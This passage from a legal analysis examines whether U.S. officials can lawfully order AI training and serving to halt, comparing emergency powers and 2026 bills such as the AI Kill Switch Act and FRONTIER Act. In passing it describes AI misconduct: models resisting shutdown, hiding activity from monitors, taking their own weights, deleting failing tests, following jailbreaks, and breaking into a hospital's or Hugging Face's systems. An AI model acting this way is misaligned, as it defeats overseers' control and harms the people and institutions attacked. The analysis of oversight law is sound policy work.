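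That officer may not suspend the order while deciding, and a decision can take weeks. On December 10, 2004, the NRC's staff suspended two licenses held by Safety Light Corporation, partly because the company had missed payments into a decommissioning fund. A board of three administrative judges refused to lift the suspension 45 days later, on January 24 (*In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation*, 2005). By then, three-quarters of Order A's term would have passed.

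Mine inspectors have a simpler power. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to withdraw people from that area until the danger ends. The order must be written and signed, and it must describe the danger and the area in detail. The operator can seek review within 30 days, but neither the reviewing commission nor a court may grant temporary relief, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 30, §817*. This power is a closer model for AI facilities than the nuclear one because it doesn't involve withdrawing a license. A surface mining regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, lets the inspector stop only the part of an operation that is causing the danger, which is a useful refinement.

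The railroad statute has the best provision on timing because a slow review can hurt the government as well as the railroad. The U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* requires an emergency order to describe the hazard and explain how the railroad can obtain relief. Under the same section, if the railroad asks for review and the review is unfinished 30 days after the order, the order lapses unless the transportation secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists.

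Congress was least specific about aircraft. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may "issue orders immediately to meet the emergency" if he believes that air safety requires immediate action. He must then open a proceeding at once, and his orders must include findings of fact. An earlier version referred to orders "essential in the interest of safety in air commerce", but Congress dropped those words as surplus when it reorganized the transportation statutes, according to a note in the Code.

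The FAA relied on the aviation provision to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, even though the provision does not mention grounding planes. The Secretary needs more explicit text because the FAA was doing familiar work in the field Congress created it to regulate, while the Secretary would be using a new power over a new industry.

### The TikTok statute

Congress has also stopped a computer service by naming it in a statute. After judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, Congress did not pass a statute until April 2024. As *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes it, the statute bars companies from acting to "distribute, maintain, or update" an application that a foreign adversary controls. It names TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance. The President may add another application only if its company has more than 1,000,000 monthly users and is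 controlled by a foreign adversary, and he finds, after public notice and a report, that it poses a significant threat to national security. The ban begins 270 days after an application comes under the statute, and the President may extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. The company can avoid the ban by selling the application to an owner the adversary does not control.

Courts did not have to decide whether "transactions" or "property" included a video app, because Congress had named TikTok and said what companies could not do for it. The remaining claims were constitutional. The D.C. Circuit rejected them all, and the Supreme Court then considered only the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the statute because the government's purpose, keeping the data of 170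 million American users from China, was unrelated to what anyone said in the videos.

That reasoning matters for an order to stop serving a model, because the operator may argue that the model's answers are speech or that its users have a right to receive them. The statute should therefore define the danger by what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than by the opinions it expresses.

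Careful drafting doesn't guarantee that a President will enforce a statute. Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts that TikTok went offline in the United States after the ruling and came back almost at once. Trump then delayed enforcement.

The table shows what courts and other tribunals have decided about these powers.

| Power | What officials must find | Limit in the text | What has come under review |
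|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a nuclear license at once | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | The license holder can challenge the evidence immediately | The evidence, before the NRC's own board (*Safety Light*, 2005) |
| Withdraw people from a mine | Imminent danger | Only the affected area, until the danger ends | The meaning of "imminent danger", on which the Seventh Circuit gave inspectors wide latitude (*Old Ben Coal*, 1975) |
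| Stop surface mining | Imminent danger to the public | The order can cover only part of the mine | Due process, in a case the government won in the Supreme Court (*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, 1981) |
| Issue an aviation emergency order | An emergency in air safety | The FAA must open a proceeding at once | Abuse of discretion, in a case the FAA won in the Ninth Circuit (*Nevada Airlines v. Bond*, 1980) |
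| Ban a foreign-controlled application | Congress named TikTok; for others, the President must find a threat | 270 days' delay, one extension, and an exemption after a sale | The First Amendment in the Supreme Court; other constitutional claims in the D.C. Circuit |

These rulings support a halt statute on other grounds, though none of them applied the major questions doctrine. *Hodel*, for example, allowed inspectors to close a surface mine before any hearing because the operator could get a prompt one afterward. It is good authority for letting a halt order take effect immediately.

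### A clear statute can still be too broad

Congress could satisfy the major questions doctrine with one sentence: "The Secretary may order any computing facility to stop, for any reason and for any length of time." An operator would struggle to challenge that wording as unclear, so it would argue instead that Congress had given away its legislative power, which the nondelegation doctrine forbids.

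The leading recent decision is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from June 2025. Congress requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, and for the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2 percent of the companies' revenue from covered services. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that Congress could not let an agency raise money without setting a maximum, but the Court rejected that argument 6–3.

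Justice Kagan applied the usual intelligible principle test. Courts look for the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its power, stated clearly enough for judges and the public to tell whether the agency has complied. The statute told the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, which Kagan read to mean no less than the subsidies required and no more. Congress had also specified who should benefit and required the services to be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

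Kagan saw no point in requiring a numeric limit. A statute that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would meet that requirement and still leave the agency free to do as it liked. Similarly, a 50-year limit on halt orders would give the Secretary no guidance.

The Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935. One of them, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, resembles the one-sentence halt statute. It clearly authorized the President to prohibit the transport of certain petroleum products, but the Court struck it down because it did not say when he should do so or for what purpose.

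The vague clause in the running example would probably do better on this test. It has a purpose, dealing with serious hazards from large computing facilities, and the word "necessary" restrains the Secretary much as "sufficient" restrained the FCC. The Court has accepted similar language, including air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". So the vague clause is likely to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine but may fail the major questions doctrine, while the one-sentence statute has the opposite problem.

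The risk under the nondelegation doctrine is still small. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, calls 2025 "another bad year for nondelegation". Kagan also wrote that courts should read a statute to fit the Constitution if they can, so a judge might well read limits into the one-sentence version rather than strike it down. The statute would then survive but give the Secretary less power than its wording suggests.

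Congress should write its own limits anyway. *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies* (Howe and Shemtob, 2025) reports that Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, doubted the intelligible principle test was enough and wanted the Court to consider other guides. A post on Notice & Comment suggests lower courts may also build on the majority's idea that broader powers need more guidance. That would matter much more for Order B than for Order A.

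### A redrafted statute

The following text would replace the Secretary's general power over computing facilities.

> (a) The Secretary may order the operator of a covered facility to do any of the following: (1) suspend the training of an AI model there; (2) stop running an AI model for users, there or at any other site the operator controls; (3) disconnect computing equipment there from all sources of electricity; (4) correct a stated fault before resuming.
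>
> (b) Before issuing an order, the Secretary must find in writing, from evidence about that facility, that (1) an AI model that the operator trains or runs there is likely to cause a critical harm within 30 days; (2) the order would prevent or substantially reduce the harm; and (3) no narrower order would do so in time.
>
> (c) "Covered facility" means a site that can supply at least 100 megawatts of electricity to computing equipment. "Critical harm" means the death or serious injury of ten or more people, or unauthorized entry into the computers of a hospital, an electric grid, a water system or another essential service, as the Secretary defines "essential service" by regulation.
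>
> (d) After public comment, the Secretary may lower the 100-megawatt threshold by regulation, to no less than 20 megawatts, so that this section continues to cover facilities able to do as much computing as a typical 100-megawatt facility could when Congress enacted this section.
>
> (e) An order may take effect immediately. It must describe the danger and state what the operator must do to resume. The Secretary must give the operator the unclassified evidence within two days and offer a hearing within ten.
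>
> (f) An order ends when the operator corrects the stated fault, and in any case after 60 days. The Secretary may renew it once, for up to 60 days, on new findings. If an operator seeks review and the court has not ruled within 30 days of the order, the order lapses unless the Secretary finds in writing that the danger continues.
>
> (g) The operator, or a customer who loses service because of the order, may seek review in the court of appeals for the circuit where the facility is. The court must apply section 706 of title 5, may stay the order, and must rule on a request for a stay within seven days.
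>
> (h) This section expires five years after its enactment. Orders then in force continue until their end dates.

Each phrase is there because of an objection that an operator could otherwise raise.

| Wording | Objection | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "suspend the training", "stop running", "disconnect" | "Measures" means inspections and repairs, not shutdowns | *Learning Resources*: Congress names an extraordinary power |
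| "or at any other site the operator controls" | A power over one building does not extend to copies of the model elsewhere | *West Virginia*: a plausible reading is not enough |
| "from all sources of electricity" | Cutting the grid connection does not include turning off private generators | The same |
| "correct a stated fault" | A power to stop does not include a power to set conditions | *Learning Resources*: a milder power may differ in kind |
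| "from evidence about that facility" | The Secretary is making national AI policy | *NFIB v. OSHA*: the power covered workplace dangers, not general ones |
| "an AI model that the operator trains or runs there" | "Hazards" means fires and leaks | *Loper Bright*: the court decides what the word means |
| "likely", "within 30 days" | The danger is remote, and nothing guides the Secretary | *Panama Refining*: Congress must supply a criterion |
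| "no narrower order would do so in time" | The Secretary ignored cheaper steps and the harm of the halt | *Michigan v. EPA*; the California supply-chain ruling |
| "at least 100 megawatts" | The power covers every office with computers | *Utility Air*: a court distrusts a reading that sweeps in small sources |
| "as the Secretary defines" | A court owes the Secretary's definition no deference | *Loper Bright*: Congress may delegate a definition |
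| "lower the threshold", "no less than 20 megawatts" | The Secretary is rewriting the statute's number | *Utility Air*; *Consumers' Research* |
| "unclassified evidence", "hearing" | The operator had no chance to answer | *Ralls*; *Hodel* |
| "after 60 days", "renew it once" | The Secretary is claiming indefinite control | *Learning Resources*: the time limits in tariff statutes |
| "section 706", "stay", "seven days" | The halt will be over before a court can act | *Changji*: review is much weaker without section 706 |
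| "expires five years after" | Congress could take the power back only over a veto | Gorsuch's reason for the doctrine |

The threshold uses electricity because an inspector can check a site's power supply more easily than the performance of thousands of chips. Crossing it only brings a facility within the statute. Because electricity is a rough measure of danger, the Secretary must also make findings about a particular model.

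Letting the Secretary define every important term would be unwise. The express delegations cited in *Loper Bright* cover modest terms within a scheme Congress had already settled. One lets the Secretary of Labor define "companionship services" for an exemption from the minimum wage. The redraft therefore lets the Secretary define only "essential service", and a court can infer from its three examples roughly what kind of service Congress meant. The Secretary could safely add emergency telephone lines by regulation, but not video games. Because a regulation takes time, the three named services count from the day Congress passes the statute.

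Congress must decide whether a court may suspend a halt order while reviewing it. It trusted mine inspectors enough to bar such temporary relief, because a judge who wrongly reopens a mine may kill the people in it. The same argument applies to a dangerous model. But an inspector can see loose rock or measure gas, while officials will often disagree about what a model is likely to do, and a wrongful halt is expensive. The redraft therefore lets a court suspend the order. Its seven-day deadline is less secure than the rest because Congress has few ways to enforce it against a court that needs more time.

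### Orders A and B under the new text

Suppose again that a model at the facility in Order A broke into a hospital's computers. The facility draws 1,000 megawatts, ten times the threshold. The statute defines such a break-in as a critical harm, so the judge no longer has to decide whether "hazards" includes software or whether a shutdown is a "measure". Even if she thinks the order raises a major question, Congress has clearly authorized it.

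The Secretary still has to show that another critical harm is likely within 30 days. The first break-in is good evidence of this if the operator has not found out how the model got onto the internet, but much weaker evidence if the operator has already disconnected the model and fixed the fault.

Order A's main weakness is now its breadth, because it stops all computing at the site. If officials know which machines run the suspect model, the Secretary must stop only those. If the model uses a tenth of the equipment, the narrower order wastes about $160 million over 60 days instead of $1.6 billion. The Secretary could justify the full halt if the model had spread through the facility's network and nobody could tell which machines were clean. A court would review that finding deferentially and would probably uphold Order A if the evidence supported it. Otherwise, the order would probably fail.

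Order B fails more plainly than before because it has no end date and the Secretary has made no findings about individual facilities. Scale alone is not a critical harm. The Secretary could issue separate orders to several operators, but would need evidence about each.

If Congress wants the Secretary to be able to halt the whole industry, it should add a separate power:

> (i) If the Secretary finds in writing that a kind of AI model is likely to cause a critical harm within 30 days at more than half of the covered facilities that train or run it, and that separate orders would come too late, the Secretary may order every covered facility to suspend work on that kind of model for up to 90 days. Only an Act of Congress may extend the suspension.

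Order B would still be unlawful as the Secretary wrote it, because it stops all computing until further notice. A new version that named one kind of model and ended after 90 days could be lawful. If the facilities total 10 gigawatts and nearly all their work involves that kind of model, the suspension would waste about $25 billion. A court would very likely call that a major question, but Congress would have clearly authorized the suspension. Nondelegation would be a more serious concern for Order B than for Order A, and the statute requires findings and sets the 90-day limit mainly to address it.

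### Would precise wording go out of date?

Kagan defended broad wording in *West Virginia* by arguing that Congress can't predict what an agency will face. Her argument applies readily to AI, because the more exactly a statute describes today's facilities, the easier it may be to build future ones that it doesn't cover. If new chips do twice as much computing with the same electricity, a facility just below 100 megawatts can double its computing without coming under the statute. An operator might also divide a 150-megawatt training run between two linked sites of 75 megawatts each.

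Adjustable thresholds deal with the first of these problems. The redraft lets the Secretary lower the figure to 20 megawatts, which allows for a fivefold improvement in efficiency. *Consumers' Research* strongly supports this approach. Congress had described universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC should redefine as technology advanced, and the challengers said this gave the agency unlimited discretion. Kagan answered that a program defined as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could change which services it subsidized, but the services still had to meet the criteria Congress had set. The Secretary could likewise change the megawatt threshold but not the purpose it serves. The definition of a covered facility needs a separate sentence on linked sites, which Congress can write now because the problem is foreseeable.

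Congress could instead base the statute on what a model can do. It might cover any model able to break into a hospital's computers without human help, however much electricity the model needs. Such a trigger would last longer than a threshold in megawatts but be harder to apply, because officials would need a reliable test and companies would dispute the results. Congress would also have to say whether to test a model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, so the answer could determine whether the statute covered both or only one. This trigger would also give the Secretary power over a model wherever it runs and before it has harmed anyone, which is much more power than Order A requires.

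An expiry date makes Congress revisit the wording, and members who want to keep the power must at least consider fixing outdated definitions. But Congress can renew an outdated text without reading it closely, or miss the deadline, as it did with the Defense Production Act. The redraft keeps existing orders in force during a lapse, though the Secretary could not issue new ones until Congress acted.

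Congress can also speed up amendments to the statute. It could commit to voting within, say, 30 days on any change the Secretary proposes, with limited debate and no revisions to the proposal, as it has done for some trade agreements. It cannot leave the change to a committee or one house, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) requires legislation to pass both houses and be presented to the President, even when Congress only wants to control how an official uses a delegated power. A fast procedure can shorten debate but cannot guarantee a majority, and either house can usually abandon the procedure by changing its own rules.

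These methods work best for changes that Congress can partly foresee, such as better chips. They would help less if a dangerous model ran on thousands of home computers and needed no large facility. A vague statute might let the Secretary try to stop such a model immediately, at the risk of losing in court. Under the redraft, the Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new power, which could take years. The TikTok statute came three years and eight months after Trump's first attempt at a ban.

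## Do the bills before Congress meet the test?

Congress has begun to write the kind of statute the Secretary in the running example lacks. Members introduced three bills in 2026 that would expressly stop some AI work, and a group of senators has been negotiating a fourth. None of them would fully authorize either Order A or Order B.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The office complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

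The July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the new powers to the Department of Homeland Security. It covers companies that offer others an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

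The phrase "such technology" could be read in two ways. If each new model counts as a separate technology, a model released in March has no revenue from the year before, so the department could not act on it until the following January. The department would reply that the phrase means a company's whole line of models. A judge might agree, because otherwise the law would usually not cover the newest models. Congress could remove the ambiguity by counting revenue from all of a company's AI systems.

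The draft also requires the department to "update" both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. A court might read "update" as narrowly as the Supreme Court read "modify" in the student loan case. The department could probably adjust the $100 million figure as chips get cheaper, but it would have more trouble using an update to cover a company that sells nothing.

### What an emergency order could stop

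The department may issue an emergency order if it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It "may include" stopping inference (running a model to produce answers), ending users' access, suspending particular accounts, or shutting the system down. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users, and confirm that it has complied.

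For a released model, this is clear congressional authorization. If the model that broke into the hospital met both thresholds and the break-in counted as a covered incident, the department could stop the developer from running it anywhere.

Order A goes further because it stops everything at the site. The bill regulates AI systems and the companies that offer them, and a landlord that only rents out machines is not a covered entity. The draft's definition of an AI system includes hardware only if it operates autonomously by using AI. That describes a robot much better than a data center, though the government might still point to the word "hardware".

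It is less certain that an order could apply to a training run. A list introduced by "may include" usually gives examples, so the department could argue that it may order any proportionate action, including switching off the cluster where the company is training its next model. The company would answer that every action on the list concerns a working system and its users. A court could use the list to narrow the general words, as the Supreme Court did in the eviction case. The draft also mentions "compute allocation" in another provision, among milder steps that companies might have to be able to take, so its drafters considered computing power but left it off the list for emergency orders.

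Some training would still fall under the listed actions. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding good results. This requires running the model, so an order to stop inference would stop this training too. But the better reading is that the order would not cover a different model in training at the same site, which has caused no incident and earned no money. If the department claimed power over all of a company's training because one released model had caused an incident, a court would probably treat that claim as a major question and find "may include" too unclear to grant such power.

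The draft sets no end date for an order and does not say when the department must lift it. A company could argue that an order is no longer proportionate once the fault is fixed, but it would have to persuade a court. The department cannot act until an incident has occurred, even if the warning signs are strong. After an incident, it can issue an order without finding that another is likely.

The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Lieu's office said the bill addressed the problems that incident had caused, but because of the testing exclusion, it might not have covered the incident itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted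 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that a model inside another company's computers has left that environment. This is a good argument, but the draft does not define "other structured testing". An unreleased model would also have to meet the requirements that the company offer it to others and earn money from it.

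### How broad is "loss of control"?

One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no harm and include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, concealing what it is doing from a monitoring mechanism, or entering a "loss-of-control scenario".

The draft defines that scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. If a programmer asks a model to make some software pass its tests, and the model deletes the tests that fail, the episode seems to qualify because nobody intended that. The draft's four examples are more alarming, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but the word "including" before them suggests that the list is not exhaustive. The department might therefore be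 able to find a covered incident at any large developer in an ordinary week.

A jailbreak could count too, because a model that follows a hacker's instructions is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. On that reading, the bill might have covered the weakness behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, unless the demonstration was structured testing.

The department would answer that every order must be proportionate, so a trivial incident justifies only a trivial response. That limit is probably enough for the power to survive a nondelegation challenge. It is less reassuring to a company that must comply with an order before it can argue that the order is disproportionate.

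A court might also read the definition more narrowly than its words suggest. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the government used a chemical weapons statute to prosecute a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The statute's definition seemed to cover this, but the Supreme Court ruled for her, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. A judge could similarly hold that a model is not out of control just because it deletes a few tests. Congress would do better to require a serious harm, or a stated likelihood of one.

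### Reconsideration and review

A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department has five days to answer. If it does not answer, the request fails, and the order stays in force throughout. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the draft sets no deadline for the court and keeps the ordinary rules on stays.

The draft does not exempt these orders from section 706 of the APA, so judges would decide for themselves what "loss-of-control scenario" means. Customers may be unable to raise the question, because the draft provides for review only at the request of the company that received the order.

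### Who can impose a $20 million fine?

The draft would let the department fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency order provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The department would hold the hearing, decide whether the company had broken the law and set the fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "Suits at common law".

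The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most to the Court. A civil penalty punishes the wrongdoer with a fine, which was traditionally a job for courts with juries. Securities fraud also closely resembled the common-law action for fraud. The Court has long made an exception for "public rights", which include immigration and tax collection, but it refused to apply that exception to the SEC's case.

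Homeland Security could still try to rely on the exception. In *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977), the Court allowed a federal agency to impose penalties for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. The Court distinguished that case in *Jarkesy* without overruling it, and a duty to switch off an AI model has no obvious common-law equivalent. But the Court also warned that the exception must be applied carefully, and a fine of $20 million a day looks very much like punishment.

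*FCC v. AT&T*, decided 8–1 on June 4, 2026, shows how Congress can avoid the problem. The Federal Communications Commission had assessed penalties of about $12 million to $80 million against each of four wireless carriers over their handling of customers' location data. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's penalty because no jury was involved, while the Second and D.C. Circuits upheld the others. The Supreme Court sided with the Commission because the orders did not oblige anyone to pay. If a carrier refuses, the Justice Department must sue and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. At that trial, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026).

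The Commission also cannot charge interest on an unpaid penalty or hold it against the carrier in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties immediately, for example by garnishing wages. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), the Court left open whether a company must pay before an appeals court will review the order.

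The Kill Switch draft does not clearly follow either model. It lets the department "assess" a fine and, separately, refer a violation to the Attorney General for a lawsuit. It does not guarantee a fresh jury trial or make the fine nonbinding until one takes place, so a company would have a strong argument that the department is doing what the SEC did. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that makes the fines collectible only after the government proves its case to a jury.

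The jury problem affects the fines more than the halt orders. An order to stop resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally issued without juries. Without enforceable fines, the department would have to rely on the Attorney General to seek an injunction. Even the maximum fine might not be enough by itself to make an operator comply. Idling the facility in Order A wastes about $27 million a day, so an operator that could not put its machines to other use might find it cheaper to disobey.

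### When Congress orders the pause itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The House bill covers AI systems that take at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, according to The Standard. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet released.

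An operator could not use the major questions doctrine against this pause, however much it cost, because Congress would have made the decision itself, as it did with TikTok. The operator could still challenge the pause on constitutional grounds, for instance by claiming that it restricts speech.

The pause would affect about as much of the industry as Order B would, but it would let facilities keep serving models that developers had already released.

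The new department would still make important decisions, and both doctrines could apply to them. It would adjust the computing threshold every year, so a company might argue that a large reduction went beyond what Congress allowed. It would also control when the pause ended. Congress can make a statute depend on an official's action, but a President who disliked AI could prolong the pause by not filling posts. Developers could sue over the delay, though courts rarely force an agency to act unless a statute sets a firm deadline.

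The permanent ban raises harder questions. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. People already disagree about whether existing models fit such descriptions, and after *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept the department's answer. The court would also be wary because reckless violations of certain provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison. Judges tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, and they can strike down a prohibition that an ordinary person cannot understand.

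Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would also "supervise" the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. If a released model turned out to be good at hacking, the department might want to take it offline while the developer fixed it. The power to supervise repairs does not clearly include the power to order that shutdown, so the major questions objection could arise again. The final text should list the orders the department may issue.

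### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. Its halt power is the most carefully drafted of the four proposals. Section 8 of the July 22 text lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Those words cover training and unreleased models, which the Kill Switch Act may not cover. The order may apply to only some users, so the Secretary could block foreign access without having to treat a chatbot conversation as an export.

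A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A company might argue that a half-trained model doesn't yet count because it hasn't passed that number. But the power over "development" would then begin only when most of the work was done, and a judge would probably avoid that result. Congress could remove the doubt by including in the definition models that a company is training to that level.

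The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The hospital break-in would not be enough unless the Secretary could show a risk of something much worse.

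The definition of "imminent" covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a risk can be present for years before any harm occurs. The Secretary might therefore use this section against a model that is dangerous but not about to hurt anyone. A company would answer that "imminent" must require more than the existence of a risk. Congress could settle the point by requiring that harm be likely within a stated number of days.

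An order usually starts as a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination and which lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed any number of times on new findings. Each order must name the developer and the model and state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it when those conditions are met. An order also binds anyone who knowingly helps the developer violate it, which could include the owner of a rented data center.

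The bill is weakest on judicial review. A company can ask the department for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the department has 30 days to decide. No court can review the order before a final one replaces it, except on certain constitutional claims. The bill preserves claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether it preserves a claim that a particular order violated due process. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire, a court may never decide whether the statute allowed it. In the running example, 45 days of idle machines would waste about $1.2 billion.

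After a final order, a company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may suspend the order or set it aside only after determining that it is arbitrary or unlawful. The judge still decides what the statute means.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the *Jarkesy* problem. The Attorney General must sue to collect the Act's civil penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, so a jury can decide disputed facts. But the company cannot use that case to challenge the final order again. Willful violations are also crimes, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

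Two other provisions could limit the government more than the sponsors expect. The first lets an official at the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the act, and only Congress can extend it to cover them.

The second provision makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army, but it would face questions about whether that reason was a pretext. If Congress passed both this bill and the Kill Switch Act as written, a developer might argue that Homeland Security could not shut down a model that posed a catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act does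 not mention section 8.

### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. By September 14, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

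If the final text expressly lets an agency block a release, the agency should have little trouble with the major questions doctrine when it blocks one. But a power to block releases does not clearly include a power to stop a training run or withdraw a model that people are already using. The model in Order A was already running when it attacked the hospital, so a power to block releases might come too late. The senators would also need to say what makes a model unsafe and whether an updated version counts as a new release.

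### The proposals compared

| Element | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to stop the work | Homeland Security | Congress | Commerce Secretary | A federal body |
| Training | Not listed | Stopped during the pause | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Serving | Covered for released models | Stopped only for unreleased models | Covered | New releases only |
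| All computing at a site | No | No | No | No |
| Size threshold | Over $100 million in computing; $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Most advanced models |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | The act takes effect | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government judges a model unsafe |
| Time limit | None | Until the department has staff and rules | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None announced |
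| Court review | D.C. Circuit | Constitutional challenge to the pause | District court, after a final order | Federal court |
| Penalties | Agency fines of up to $20 million a day | Fines and prison | Court fines of up to $10 million a day; prison | None announced |
| Status | In a House committee | In House and Senate committees | In House committees | No text by September 14 |

Order A would come closest to surviving under the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Secretary could stop the suspect model at that facility and everywhere else, but would need a final order to stop it for more than 45 days. The Secretary could not halt unrelated computing in the building. Order B would fail under all three introduced bills. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop new training across the industry, but by an act of Congress rather than an order from the Secretary.

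### What could still pass

The three introduced bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. On November 26, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill went to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, and the Senate version went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

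Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her November 19 outline would keep state laws stricter than the federal one, which the July text would have overridden in areas such as incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both houses in January, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is too few to override a veto, so a new halt power will need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.
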